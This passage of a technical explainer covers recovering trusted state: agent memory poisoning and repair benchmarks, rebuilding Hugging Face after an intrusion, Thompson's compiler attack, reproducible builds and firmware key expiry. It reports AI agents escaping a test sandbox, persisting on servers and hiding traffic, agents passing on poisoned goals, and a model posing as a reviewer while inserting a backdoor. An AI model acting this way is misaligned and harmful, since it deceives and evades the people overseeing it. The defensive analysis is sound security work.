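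An *update broker* could do that. This is a program outside the agent that runs under its own principal, and only it can write to the self-state. The agent sends it a proposed change, and the broker accepts it, refuses it or holds it for a person. Unlike a file permission, the broker can take into account what kind of self-state would change, what the agent is working on and where the information came from. Chen and colleagues don't know which combination of these would be enough to recognize an attack.

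*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a common format for agent memory systems, includes an approval step of this kind. A reviewer sees the proposed memory next to the current state, and the agent can't recall the new memory until the reviewer approves it. A write goes to the reviewer if the agent asks for approval or the write matches a policy. A compromised agent could choose not to ask, so the policy has to cover every write that matters. An optional feature approves a type of change automatically after the reviewer has made the same decision several times. An attacker could exploit this by submitting harmless notes first and a harmful one of the same type later.

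The remaining proposal is to give different parts of the self-state different authority. An agent that needs to add to its memory all day may have no reason to change its instructions, settings or schedule of automatic tasks.

Published guidance for companies is less specific. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announces a guide to deploying agents securely. The announcement lists memory safeguards as part of an eight-phase process and recommends assuming that a breach has already occurred, but it doesn't mention baselines. Veeam's *Anthropic Just Wrote the Case for Data & AI Trust* reports that Anthropic advises capturing a known-good baseline so that an organization can identify a clean state and restore it after a compromise. Veeam sells backup software and presents the advice as support for its products, so its report is weak evidence of what the guide recommends. A single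 baseline suits instructions that rarely change, but restoring an agent's memory to it would delete everything the agent has learned since.

### Strict instructions and versioned memory in the office

The office could therefore protect the agent's instructions differently from its memory. The administrator moves the instruction file, settings and task schedule to a folder that only he can change, and stores a full copy and a hash of each on another machine. Before every session, a program that the agent can't alter compares the files and their permissions with this reference. If anything differs, the agent doesn't start. When the office needs a new rule, the administrator edits the file, asks a colleague to review it and captures a new anchor. Since legitimate changes always follow this procedure, the office treats any other change as an incident.

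The memory file goes to a broker, which saves each note as a new version and never overwrites old ones. With each version it records the time and a list of the documents and earlier notes that the agent had opened in that session. The broker gets this list from the mail server and its own records rather than from the agent, because a compromised agent might leave out the malicious attachment.

On Wednesday the agent opens the attachment and tries to add the forwarding rule to its instructions. The attempt fails and sets off an alarm. The agent also submits the note saying that management has approved the outside address, and the broker accepts it because it looks like any other note. Suppose the agent had written 36 notes between Monday's capture and the attachment, and writes another 24, including the false one, before the administrator looks into the alarm on Friday. He has three options:

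| Repair | Notes removed |
|---|---|
| Restore Monday's memory | 60 |
| Restore the last version before the agent opened the attachment | 24 |
| Remove the notes from the session with the attachment and all notes based on them | 8 |

In the last case, six notes come from the session itself. The other two are summaries that the agent wrote on Thursday with the false note in its context. The administrator can read all eight in a few minutes and put back the good ones. He couldn't do this with Monday's copy alone, because it doesn't record where the later notes came from.

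Even without the forwarding rule, the false note might do harm before Friday, because the agent could read it and decide to send contracts to the "approved" address. The office can prevent this by keeping permissions out of memory. The administrator keeps a list of approved recipients with the other strictly protected files, and the mail server refuses to send contracts to anyone else. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a system that lets an agent store a claim must still check whether the claim is true and whether the agent may act on it.

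The administrator should also check files other than the memory file. In experiments described by Lin and colleagues, agents with harmful goals saved those goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers turned off the official memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. A broker can't protect a shared folder that the agent writes to directly.

Restoring an old version can also undo decisions that people made after it. If a client asked on Tuesday for the office to delete her personal details, Monday's memory still contains them. Lin and colleagues therefore require the restored memory to equal

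$$P_t\big(L(M_{t_0})\big),$$

where $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the recovery point, $L$ selects the part that the agent uses and $P_t$ applies all current deletions and access restrictions. The office needs to record those decisions somewhere that the rollback doesn't affect. No rollback of memory can recall a contract that the agent has already sent.

### How much good memory a repair removes

Removing everything that might derive from a bad source can be very destructive. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory, on ten long conversations. Deleting a source in LinEra makes all memories that depend on it unreadable. When the model had summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the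 model had summarized four messages at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. The office agent's memory would also be easier to repair if the agent started a new session for each email and wrote short, separate notes.

Leaving the derived memories in place can also hurt performance. In another experiment Lin and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly developed new skills from old ones, some of them harmful. Removing only the original harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, while removing all their descendants as well restored more, but not all of it.

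*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents clean up their own memory. In each of 310 cases, the researchers exposed an agent to malicious content while its memory also held useful information. One example is a supplier's document with payment details valid only until 30 June. An agent that stores the details without the date may pay an obsolete account in July. The researchers later asked the agent to repair its memory, using the same neutral request in every case, so the agent had to find the bad entry itself. They tested 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model.

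The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases on average. In those cases, the results of the repair were:

| Result | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| The agent removed or neutralized the malicious memory | 86.3% |
| It kept all the useful memories that the test required | 62.5% |
| It did both | 56.1% |

In 37.5% of the poisoned cases, the agent lost at least one useful memory. A case counts as a failure whether one useful memory disappears or all of them do, so this figure isn't the share of memories lost. In 30.2% of cases, the agent removed the malicious memory but lost something useful. A test that checked only for the malicious memory would have counted these as successes.

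The success rate for doing both ranged from 21% to 93%. The lowest and highest rates both came from the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent programs and models, so an office can't tell from the memory system alone how easy a memory will be to repair. The researchers ran each case once per combination. A model graded most of the results and agreed with human graders about 91% of the time, but it was also one of the three models under test. The benchmark measures agents' own repairs, so it doesn't show how well restoring a protected earlier copy would have worked.

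Munirathinam compared seven repair procedures on a memory store with 30 malicious entries, using a benchmark called PurgeBench. Let $E$ measure how completely a procedure removes the malicious entries, $U$ how much useful memory it keeps and $R$ how well it prevents the malicious content from coming back. The score is

$$\frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R.$$

Doing nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because $U$ is zero. The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A set of content detectors scored 0.036. They look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible claims. Munirathinam created both memorywire and the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation. The result also depends on correct source labels, which a compromised agent could falsify if it wrote them itself.

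Deleting by source failed completely when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise accurate memory from a trusted source. For example, a note might give a supplier's correct phone number and add that the supplier's invoices need no approval. None of the automatic procedures could remove the instruction without destroying the useful fact, so memorywire's recovery tool hides such entries until a person reviews them.

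## Rebuilding software when existing copies are in doubt

Nobody can read every file on thousands of servers, so after an intrusion on that scale, the owner may prefer to discard the doubtful machines and build new ones. The new machines are only as trustworthy as the software copies they start from, and those copies are only as trustworthy as the source code and tools that produced them.

### What OpenAI's agents could change at Hugging Face

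In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs the attack. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and they believe the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to another passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

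The agents got in through malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's data-processing program reveal passwords and keys and then run the agents' code. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT firm noze, reports that they gained full control of a server and put programs that restarted themselves on eleven servers. They stole a credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters, and they found a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue themselves valid credentials. Through a compromised app they could also change Hugging Face's source code, and they opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe the automated system that builds and tests the company's software.

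An intruder's access to the source code matters most for recovery. Servers like these start from *images*, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run. An intruder who can change the source code can corrupt every image the company later builds from it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. According to noze, the hashes of the images and packages matched the expected ones. A review of the source code found no unauthorized commits (recorded changes), branches or changes to the build instructions. A pull request normally needs a branch with a new commit, so the agents may have used an existing branch, or the review may have counted only changes that took effect.

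Neither the disclosure nor noze says when the expected hashes were recorded or where Hugging Face kept them, so the agents may have been able to reach the list. Users who had noted an image's hash before 9 July would have a reference the agents could not reach. noze also notes that no independent forensic firm had yet confirmed the findings.

### Why replacing machines can be cheaper than inspecting them

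Hugging Face's disclosure said only that the company had rebuilt the compromised machines. The scale of the work emerged on 27 July in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by corporate security chiefs. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, says that Hugging Face contributed to the post-mortem and had rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The security training company SANS gives the same figure in a commentary by Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem. Both accounts therefore rely on the same report, and neither says whether that is a third of the servers, the clusters or something else.

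The responders rebuilt so much because they couldn't classify some files. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the infrastructure, and it closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about, so the rebuilt third probably includes machines that held nothing worse than exercise code.

Inspection was also difficult for other reasons. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents greatly increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest only after reproducing the agents' encoding.

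A small calculation shows when replacement is the better choice. Let $R$ be the cost of rebuilding a machine, $I$ the cost of inspecting it and $p$ the chance that it is compromised. Let $f$ be the chance that an inspection misses a compromise, and $L$ the loss if a compromised machine goes back into service. If the company inspects first and rebuilds only the machines that fail, the expected cost per machine is

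$$I + p(1-f)R + pfL.$$

Suppose that rebuilding a machine takes three hours of work and inspecting it takes one, that a tenth of the machines are compromised, and that a missed compromise does harm equivalent to 400 hours of work. If inspections miss a quarter of compromises, inspecting first and rebuilding only the machines that fail averages the equivalent of about 11 hours per machine, against three for rebuilding everything. Nearly all of the difference comes from missed compromises, so faster inspection hardly helps. With these invented figures, inspecting first is better only if it misses fewer than about 4% of compromises. The formula leaves out harmless machines that fail the inspection. Many will fail when exercise code looks like a rootkit, and the company then has to both inspect and rebuild them.

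Machines are easy to replace only if they hold nothing unique. A company can start a hundred identical web servers from one image, but it can't recreate a customer database that way. In Hugging Face's case, noze reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it.

### What the clean images depended on

A clean image had to be older than the intrusion, which may have begun earlier than the timeline shows. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. The researchers who examined the activity stressed that they had no evidence of a breach in May. An image from June is therefore probably clean, but a cautious responder would prefer one from before 13 May, even though it would lack two months of updates.

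The old images also contained the flaws that had let the agents in, so if Hugging Face had restored the June version of its data-processing program unchanged, the agents could have returned by the same route. The company fixed the flaws, so it presumably had to build at least one new image after the agents had gained write access to the source code. It also had to replace the stolen credentials, because a newly built server would still accept a stolen token that remained valid.

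A new image has no earlier hash to match, so whether it can be trusted depends on the source code, which the company reviewed, and on the programs that built the image from that code. The most important of these is the compiler, which translates human-readable source code into instructions for the processor.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reviewing source code isn't enough. A compiler is a program, often written in the language it translates. To make a new version, programmers compile its source code with the old version.

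Thompson first showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. Programmers write `\v` for a character whose code is 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, they put the number 11 in its source code and compile it. They can then replace the number with `\v`, because the new compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later version gets the number from the compiler that built it, even though the number is no longer in the source code.

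An attacker can pass on a backdoor in the same way. Write $c(s)$ for the program that compiler $c$ makes from source code $s$. Let $c_0$ be the honest compiler and $s$ its source code. The attacker makes an altered copy of the source code, $s^*$, with two additions:

- When the compiler recognizes the source code of the login program, it inserts a backdoor that accepts a password known to the attacker.
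- When it recognizes the compiler's own source code, it inserts both additions.

The attacker compiles the altered copy once, which gives the corrupt compiler $c^* = c_0(s^*)$. He installs it and deletes $s^*$, so that only the honest source code remains. When somebody later compiles that honest code, the corrupt compiler recognizes it, puts the additions back and produces another copy of itself:

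$$c^*(s) = c^*.$$

The second addition must contain a description of itself in order to insert itself. This is possible because a program can print its own complete source code. Thompson opened the lecture with an example of such a program.

A reviewer who reads the source code of both the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling everything from a trusted old copy of the source code doesn't help, because the corrupt compiler $c^*$ adds the backdoor again. A stored copy of the compiler's executable file helps if someone made it before the attacker installed $c^*$.

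The attack depends on recognizing the right source code. Thompson's version searched for particular text, so a large enough change to the login program or the compiler would have defeated it. In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published Thompson's original code, which is about a hundred lines long. Criminals have used related methods. The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, infected a component of the Delphi programming tools, which then put the virus into every program the developer compiled.

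### Comparing builds from independent parties

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Several people can then build a program separately and compare hashes. If one person gets a different hash, their source code, tools or machine differs from the others'.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the time or a folder name into the output file, or process the source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers fix this by using a fixed date, removing the folder names and sorting the files. The Reproducible Builds project has worked on these problems for more than a decade, and in its tests well over 90% of the packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, build identically.

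The method works best against an attack on one build machine. The SolarWinds intruders replaced a source file on the company's build server while the compiler was running, then restored the original. The source code looked clean and the company's signature on the product was genuine, but anyone who had rebuilt it elsewhere from the clean source would have got a different file. The same check would give better evidence about Hugging Face's images than a stored list of hashes, because the agents couldn't have altered a rebuild on an outsider's machine by editing the list.

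However, if every builder uses the same corrupt compiler, they all get the same corrupt file. This is a danger because exact reproduction usually requires everyone to use the same compiler version, which most people download as a finished program from the same publisher.

Comparing independent builds also does not detect malicious source code. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, had hidden in the published source packages. Independent parties who built from those packages would have produced matching files that all contained the backdoor.

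### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s_A$ its source code and $T$ a different compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, $A$ is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code, and the tester first confirms that $A(s_A) = A$. The test then has two stages:

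$$B_1 = T(s_A), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s_A).$$

Finally, the tester compares $B_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$B_1$ will differ from $A$, and may be larger or slower, because $T$ translates code in its own way. But $B_1$ and an uncorrupted $A$ both carry out the instructions in $s_A$, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and if both compile $s_A$, the results should be identical. Thompson's corrupt compiler would fail this comparison because its output contains the two additions and $B_2$ doesn't, unless $T$ inserted them too.

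Wheeler proves that, under certain assumptions, a match means $A$ corresponds to its source code. $T$ must translate $s_A$ correctly. $T$ may have faults, or even contain malicious code, provided these don't affect this compilation. Compiling must give the same result each time, so $s_A$ can't depend on the clock or on random numbers. The tester must also be able to trust the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files.

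Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including GCC's widely used C compiler, with an Intel compiler as $T$. He also showed that it detected compilers deliberately corrupted to test it. A mismatch does not prove an attack. In his first experiment, on a small compiler called TinyCC, he traced the differences to ordinary bugs.

How much a match shows depends on the choice of $T$. Wheeler points out that age can provide independence. If $T$ is much older than $A$ and they share no code, whoever wrote $T$ would have had to foresee $A$'s source code to plant the right addition. A compiler on a factory-made disc from 2005, for instance, can't contain a modern AI system's tampering, but a download labelled 2005 might.

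Old compilers often can't compile new source code. GCC 4.7, from 2012, was the last version that an ordinary C compiler could build. Later versions use C++, and the latest ones need features that a compiler from 2005 doesn't support. The tester can use the old compiler to build an intermediate version and use that to build a newer one, but then has to keep the source code of every version in between.

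### Building everything from a tiny seed

In *bootstrapping*, the builder starts from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, then compiles everything else from source code, including the compilers.

GNU Guix, a software distribution, announced in April 2023 that its more than 22,000 packages were now built from a 357-byte seed program. The seed reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments between them, and writes the corresponding bytes to a file. The seed itself can be written as 714 of these digits, short enough for a patient reader with a processor manual to check what each instruction does. Guix had previously started from about 250 MB of compiled programs, which was too much for anyone to check this way.

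From the seed, the builder makes a slightly more convenient version of the same tool, then an assembler, which lets people write instructions as words instead of digits. The assembler builds a simple compiler for part of the C language. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which includes a more capable compiler that can compile TinyCC. TinyCC compiles an old version of GCC, and successive versions of GCC lead to a modern one. A Thompson attack in an earlier compiler can't carry over to the new one, because the process doesn't use any already-built compiler.

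Besides the 357 bytes, the 2023 version of the process still needed a prebuilt copy of the Guile language interpreter (about 25 MB) to direct the steps and an existing Linux kernel to run on. An altered kernel could change files as the compiler reads or writes them. Another project, live-bootstrap, can start without an existing operating system and build simple kernels until it can build Linux. Both projects still rely on the processor and the firmware on its circuit board being trustworthy.

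A small seed also doesn't reduce the amount of source code that somebody has to review. The compilers between the seed and a modern GCC contain millions of lines. Bootstrapping means that every malicious instruction must have come from the source code, the kernel, the interpreter or the hardware, and people can at least read the source code.

### When one model writes the code and the tools

AI's effect on these methods has to be inferred from how they work, and the main question is how much independence remains if every party uses the same model.

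All three methods check that a program corresponds to its source code, so a flaw that a model writes into the source code will pass. Where a model writes most of the code, as Claude does at Anthropic, this may be the easiest route for an attack. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent that spent 34 hours, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, trying to get malicious code into a real project alongside a working bug fix. Using another account, it claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A bystander who read the code raised the alarm, and the maintainer rejected it. If he had accepted it, every independent rebuild would have reproduced the malicious program exactly.

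Reproducible builds lose some of their independence if the same model sets up every builder's machine. Suppose that five organizations rebuild a program, and that each has a 5% chance of a compromise, independent of the others. The chance that all five are compromised is $0.05^5$, or about one in 3.2 million. Now add a 1% chance that the model they all use has tampered with all their machines in the same way. The chance that all five are compromised becomes

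$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^5 \approx 0.01,$$

or about one in a hundred, and a sixth or a sixtieth organization with the same model would hardly reduce it. These numbers are invented, but a shared cause limits the value of additional builders whatever the exact figures are.

In diverse double-compiling, a model that wrote both $A$ and $T$ could have put the same addition in each. The addition might also recognize a compiler by what the code does rather than by particular text, which would make it more likely than Thompson's to survive a rewrite. The tester could ask an unrelated model to write a new $T$, which is easier than it sounds because $T$ can be slow and needs to compile only one program. But two models with different names may not be independent if one learned from the other's output.

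Hugging Face's investigation happened to have some independence of this kind. After commercial models refused the work, the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The models suspected of the attack turned out to be OpenAI's. Hugging Face didn't choose GLM-5.2 for its independence, since the company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack.

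Old tools offer more independence than a second model. A builder could start from the 357-byte seed, use only source code published before AI systems could write programs, and end with a GCC from the 2010s. That compiler could then serve as $T$ in a test of a modern one. The builder would have to get the old source code from copies with a proven date and check any recent fixes needed to compile it today, because a model may have written them.

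The same model must also have no part in the test. If it writes the script that runs the two stages and compares the results, the script can print "identical" whatever the files contain. Attestation could confirm which script the machine had loaded, but not that the script reports the true result. The tester should write the few commands by hand, run them on a machine that the model has never administered, and compare the hashes of the two files on another machine.

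## Keeping references valid and usable over years

Source code from the 2010s can help test a modern compiler only if someone has kept it readable and others can still verify its date. The references used for routine checks and restorations also go out of date as legitimate changes accumulate. The office can capture a new reference, but it may then record a compromised state as trusted.

### Approving each anchor against the last

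*Re-anchoring* reduces this risk by reviewing what has changed since the previous anchor before capturing a new one. The administrator starts with an anchor $A_0$ that he and a colleague have examined in full. A week later he compares the system with $A_0$, traces every difference to a decision somebody in the office made, and only then captures $A_1$. The next week he compares the system with $A_1$, and so on. Each review covers one week's changes, few enough for a person to read properly.

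A mistake in this chain persists. If the administrator approves a malicious line in week 10, the line becomes part of $A_{10}$, and no later weekly comparison will show it to him again. The newest anchor is certain to be sound only if $A_0$ was sound and every approval since then was right. If each approval has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ were right is

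$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If each weekly capture has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of a year without errors is $0.99^{52}$, or about 59%. Over two years it falls to 35%. Capturing less often may not help. A monthly review covers more than four times as many changes, and if it is that much more likely to miss something, the chance of a year without errors is still about 59%.

A reviewer's errors, like a scanner's misses, are seldom independent. If each capture has a 1% risk of error, the chance that all 52 captures in a year are sound could be from 48%, if no year has more than one error, to 99%, if an error in one capture always means errors in all of them. The 1% is an invented figure, and an attacker would try to raise the actual risk by acting when the usual reviewer is on holiday.

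Keeping $A_0$ lets the administrator review every mistaken approval a second time. When the administrator compares the present system directly with $A_0$, the line from week 10 appears on the list again. If this annual comparison catches 80% of the earlier mistakes, the chance that no mistake remains rises from 59% to about 90%. The weekly anchors then show when the line first appeared and who approved it.

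The oldest anchor also reveals changes too small to notice one at a time. In the earlier example of a model that answers "blue" 60% of the time, 515 answers from each date were enough to detect a fall to 50%. If the share falls by one point a month for ten months, reliably detecting each monthly change would take about 50,000 answers from each date, but comparing the answers after ten months with the first month's would still take only 515.

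### Old flaws and rollback protection

An old anchor is useful for comparison but can be dangerous to run. Like Hugging Face's old images, a disk image from three years ago contains flaws that its publishers have since fixed. It may also accept the passwords of people who have left, and its list of revoked certificates is three years out of date. The publisher's signature on the old software is still valid, so an attacker can install a genuine old version and exploit a known flaw in it.

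*Rollback protection* stops a device from accepting outdated updates, even if their signatures are valid. The device stores a minimum version number, $v_{\min}$, in memory where the number can only go up. It accepts an update with version number $v$ only if the signature is valid and $v \geq v_{\min}$. The same rule can make a sound anchor impossible to restore if its version number is below $v_{\min}$.

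*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) addresses this conflict for firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer and runs its components. It is the public draft of NIST SP 800-193, which NIST finalized in May 2018. Under the draft, a protected device must be able to block unauthorized rollbacks to an earlier version with a security weakness. An earlier NIST guideline had only recommended rollback protection, according to an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*.

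The draft still allows authorized rollback, because an update may turn out to be faulty. A device might require a person to be physically present, for instance to press a button or move a jumper on the circuit board. Neither a remote console nor any signal that malicious software could imitate meets this requirement. Regenscheid warns that a rogue administrator with access to the machine could misuse this method.

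The draft recommends that recovery after an attack end at a recent version, in several stages if necessary. The office could do the same with its own disk images. The administrator would start the old image on a machine with no network connection, install the later security updates from a disk prepared on a clean computer, and replace every password and key before reconnecting the machine. If he stopped after restoring the old image, the attackers could return through the original flaw. Regenscheid describes this danger as an attack/recovery cycle.

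The draft sets a lower standard for a device's configuration data. A device may treat the data as "known good" based partly on having started successfully with them. A successful start shows that the data work, but an attacker's settings may work equally well.

Microchip's *Recovery from the Latest Firmware Version* describes a design that keeps the newest firmware as a write-protected recovery image until someone authorizes another download. Recovering from this image avoids restoring old flaws, but it doesn't help if the newest version is malicious, so the owner also needs an older copy stored elsewhere.

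Whoever controls $v_{\min}$ can also use it to make anchors useless. An AI agent with permission to publish updates could release version 9,999 and raise the minimum to match, so the device would reject every older image. A person should therefore control the minimum and raise it only after a new version has run without trouble for some weeks.

### The expiry of the 2011 Secure Boot certificates

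The keys and certificates that people use to check a system also age. Secure Boot, introduced with Windows 8, has a PC's firmware verify the signature of each program that runs before Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes Secure Boot's hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key, which typically belongs to the computer's manufacturer, is at the top. Holders of the Key Exchange Keys (KEKs) below it can change two lists. The DB lists the signers and programs that the firmware accepts, and the DBX lists those it must reject.

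Microsoft issued its certificates for this system in 2011, and they expired in 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the dates:

| Certificate | Main use | Expiry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Authorizing changes to the two lists | 24 June |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Approving other companies' startup programs | 27 June |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Approving Windows' own startup program | 19 October |

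Expiry didn't stop computers from starting. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) said in February that they would continue to work normally, and Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* gives the same assurance about the October expiry. But a PC that has only the 2011 KEK can no longer receive new entries for its list of forbidden programs, because Microsoft could sign them with that key only until 24 June.

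BlackLotus, an attack discovered in 2023, got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers by using older startup programs with known flaws. Secure Boot accepted these programs until Microsoft revoked their signatures. A computer with only the old certificates can't receive the next such revocation, so it will keep accepting the flawed program, and its owner will see no sign of this in normal use. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) calls this a degraded security state.

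Microsoft issued replacement Secure Boot certificates in 2023 and spent about two years distributing them, but Windows Latest reports that a "meaningful number" of devices still lacked them at the June deadline. Microsoft announced on 14 July that it would keep installing them for months. It had also paused the replacement on devices with known faults, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). Some older devices may never get the new certificates because their manufacturers no longer update them, according to Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026). Microsoft's engineers confirmed in Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) that a supported computer switched off for months can still install them.

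On some HP computers, an update meant to prepare for the change triggered another integrity check. BitLocker, which encrypts Windows disks, keeps its key in the computer's security chip. The chip releases the key only if the startup measurements match stored values. Windows Latest's *HP admits its latest BIOS update is bricking Windows 11* (2026) explains that HP's April 2026 firmware update changed those measurements. The update was legitimate, but the stored values still described the old firmware, so the computers required a recovery key at every restart. HP warned that the new certificates might also fail to install in that state.

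An administrator of more than 7,000 HP computers reported the same fault in July, even with the latest firmware. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026), he fixed it on one model by going back to the previous firmware. Doing that on thousands of machines would be slow and would undo any repairs made in the newer version.

Replacing the certificates can also make an old state unusable. Fakti.bg warns that a computer already using the new startup program will produce errors if it goes back to the old certificates. An older PC might therefore fail to start after its firmware is reset to factory defaults, one of the recovery states Regenscheid lists.

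Stored Windows images can also lose access to Windows Update. Mynavi News' *Windows Updateの証明書が2027年に期限切れ、影響を受けるOSと対処方法* (2026) reports that the certificates for connecting to the service expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. A computer without the replacements won't be able to connect, so it can't receive the update that contains them. If the office restores a Windows 10 image from May 2026 in July 2027, the administrator will have to download the missing update from Microsoft's online catalogue on another computer and install it by hand. This works only for supported versions of Windows. He would do better to store the update with the image now.

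### Test keys in shipped firmware

With an expiry date, people at least know when to act. *PKfail*, which the security company Binarly published in July 2024, disclosed that hundreds of device models relied on an untrustworthy Platform Key. Firmware suppliers had created the keys for testing, and some of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Computer manufacturers were supposed to replace the keys but often didn't, and several shipped the same one.

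The private half of one such key leaked, in 2023 according to Binarly (2025) and in 2022 according to TechSpot. Anyone who has it can add their own KEK, use that KEK to change the lists of accepted and forbidden programs, and then start malicious software that passes the signature check.

Candid.Technology reports that more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had an untrusted Platform Key, and that the affected releases ran from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly also let people upload firmware for checking, and LABScon's *PKfail* (2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8%, had an untrusted key. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all PCs, since people who had doubts about their computers were probably more likely to upload.

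The firmware industry knew about the problem in 2016 but later forgot it, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*. Comparing an affected computer with its original state would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was there from the start. An anchor should therefore include a fingerprint of the Platform Key, so that when researchers publish a list of bad keys, the administrator can check years of stored anchors against it in minutes.

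Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* advises owners to replace the key, assume that the device is compromised, and check and replace the KEKs and both lists. Replacement isn't always possible. Boot Guard, another startup check, relies on a key whose hash the manufacturer permanently fuses into the hardware, so a leak is very hard to repair. Regenscheid writes that updatable keys let the owner recover from a leak but may be easier for an attacker to tamper with.

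### Renewing timestamps before they weaken

The evidence of an anchor's date also expires. A signed timestamp is convincing only while nobody can forge the timestamping service's signature or find different data with the same hash. *Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998), a 2007 internet standard, explains how to renew timestamps before either becomes possible.

If only the signature method is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has a service with a stronger method timestamp the result. The archive doesn't have to read the data again. If the hash function is weakening, it does. Let $d$ be the data, $S$ the series of timestamps so far and $H'$ a stronger hash function. The archive computes

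$$h' = H'\big(H'(d) \,\|\, H'(S)\big)$$

and gets a timestamp for $h'$. Including $S$ preserves the original date. Without it, the new timestamp would show only that the data existed on the day of renewal.

Rehashing 400 TB of training data would take one processor about four and a half days at 1 GB a second. Before starting, the administrator has to check the data against the old hash while that hash is still trustworthy. All of this work has to be done on a machine that the AI agent can't reach.

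A hash function can become unsafe for some purposes before others. In 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method doesn't let an attacker make a file that matches the hash of an existing honest file. But an agent that prepares a file for capture could make a harmless version and a malicious one with the same hash, submit the first for review and swap in the second later.

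Large quantum computers would break the signature methods in common use, including RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with such a computer could compute a timestamping service's private key from its public key, then sign timestamps for any past date. Hashes would be much less affected, because finding data to match a given SHA-256 hash would still take about $2^{128}$ steps. A hash printed in an old newspaper doesn't depend on a signature, so it would remain good evidence.

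In August 2024, NIST approved new signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. In a common version of one of them, ML-DSA, a signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Another, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes. These sizes hardly matter for an archive that adds one signature a week. The archive has to renew old timestamps before anyone builds a quantum computer that can forge the old signatures, and nobody knows when that will be. Renewing now takes little effort, and an archive that renews too late can't repair the gap afterwards.

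### Restore tests and lost formats

A reference can have a valid hash and date and still be useless. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, deleted its main database by mistake. The team then found that the regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and that the mail system had rejected the error messages. They recovered from a six-hour-old copy that an engineer had made for another purpose.

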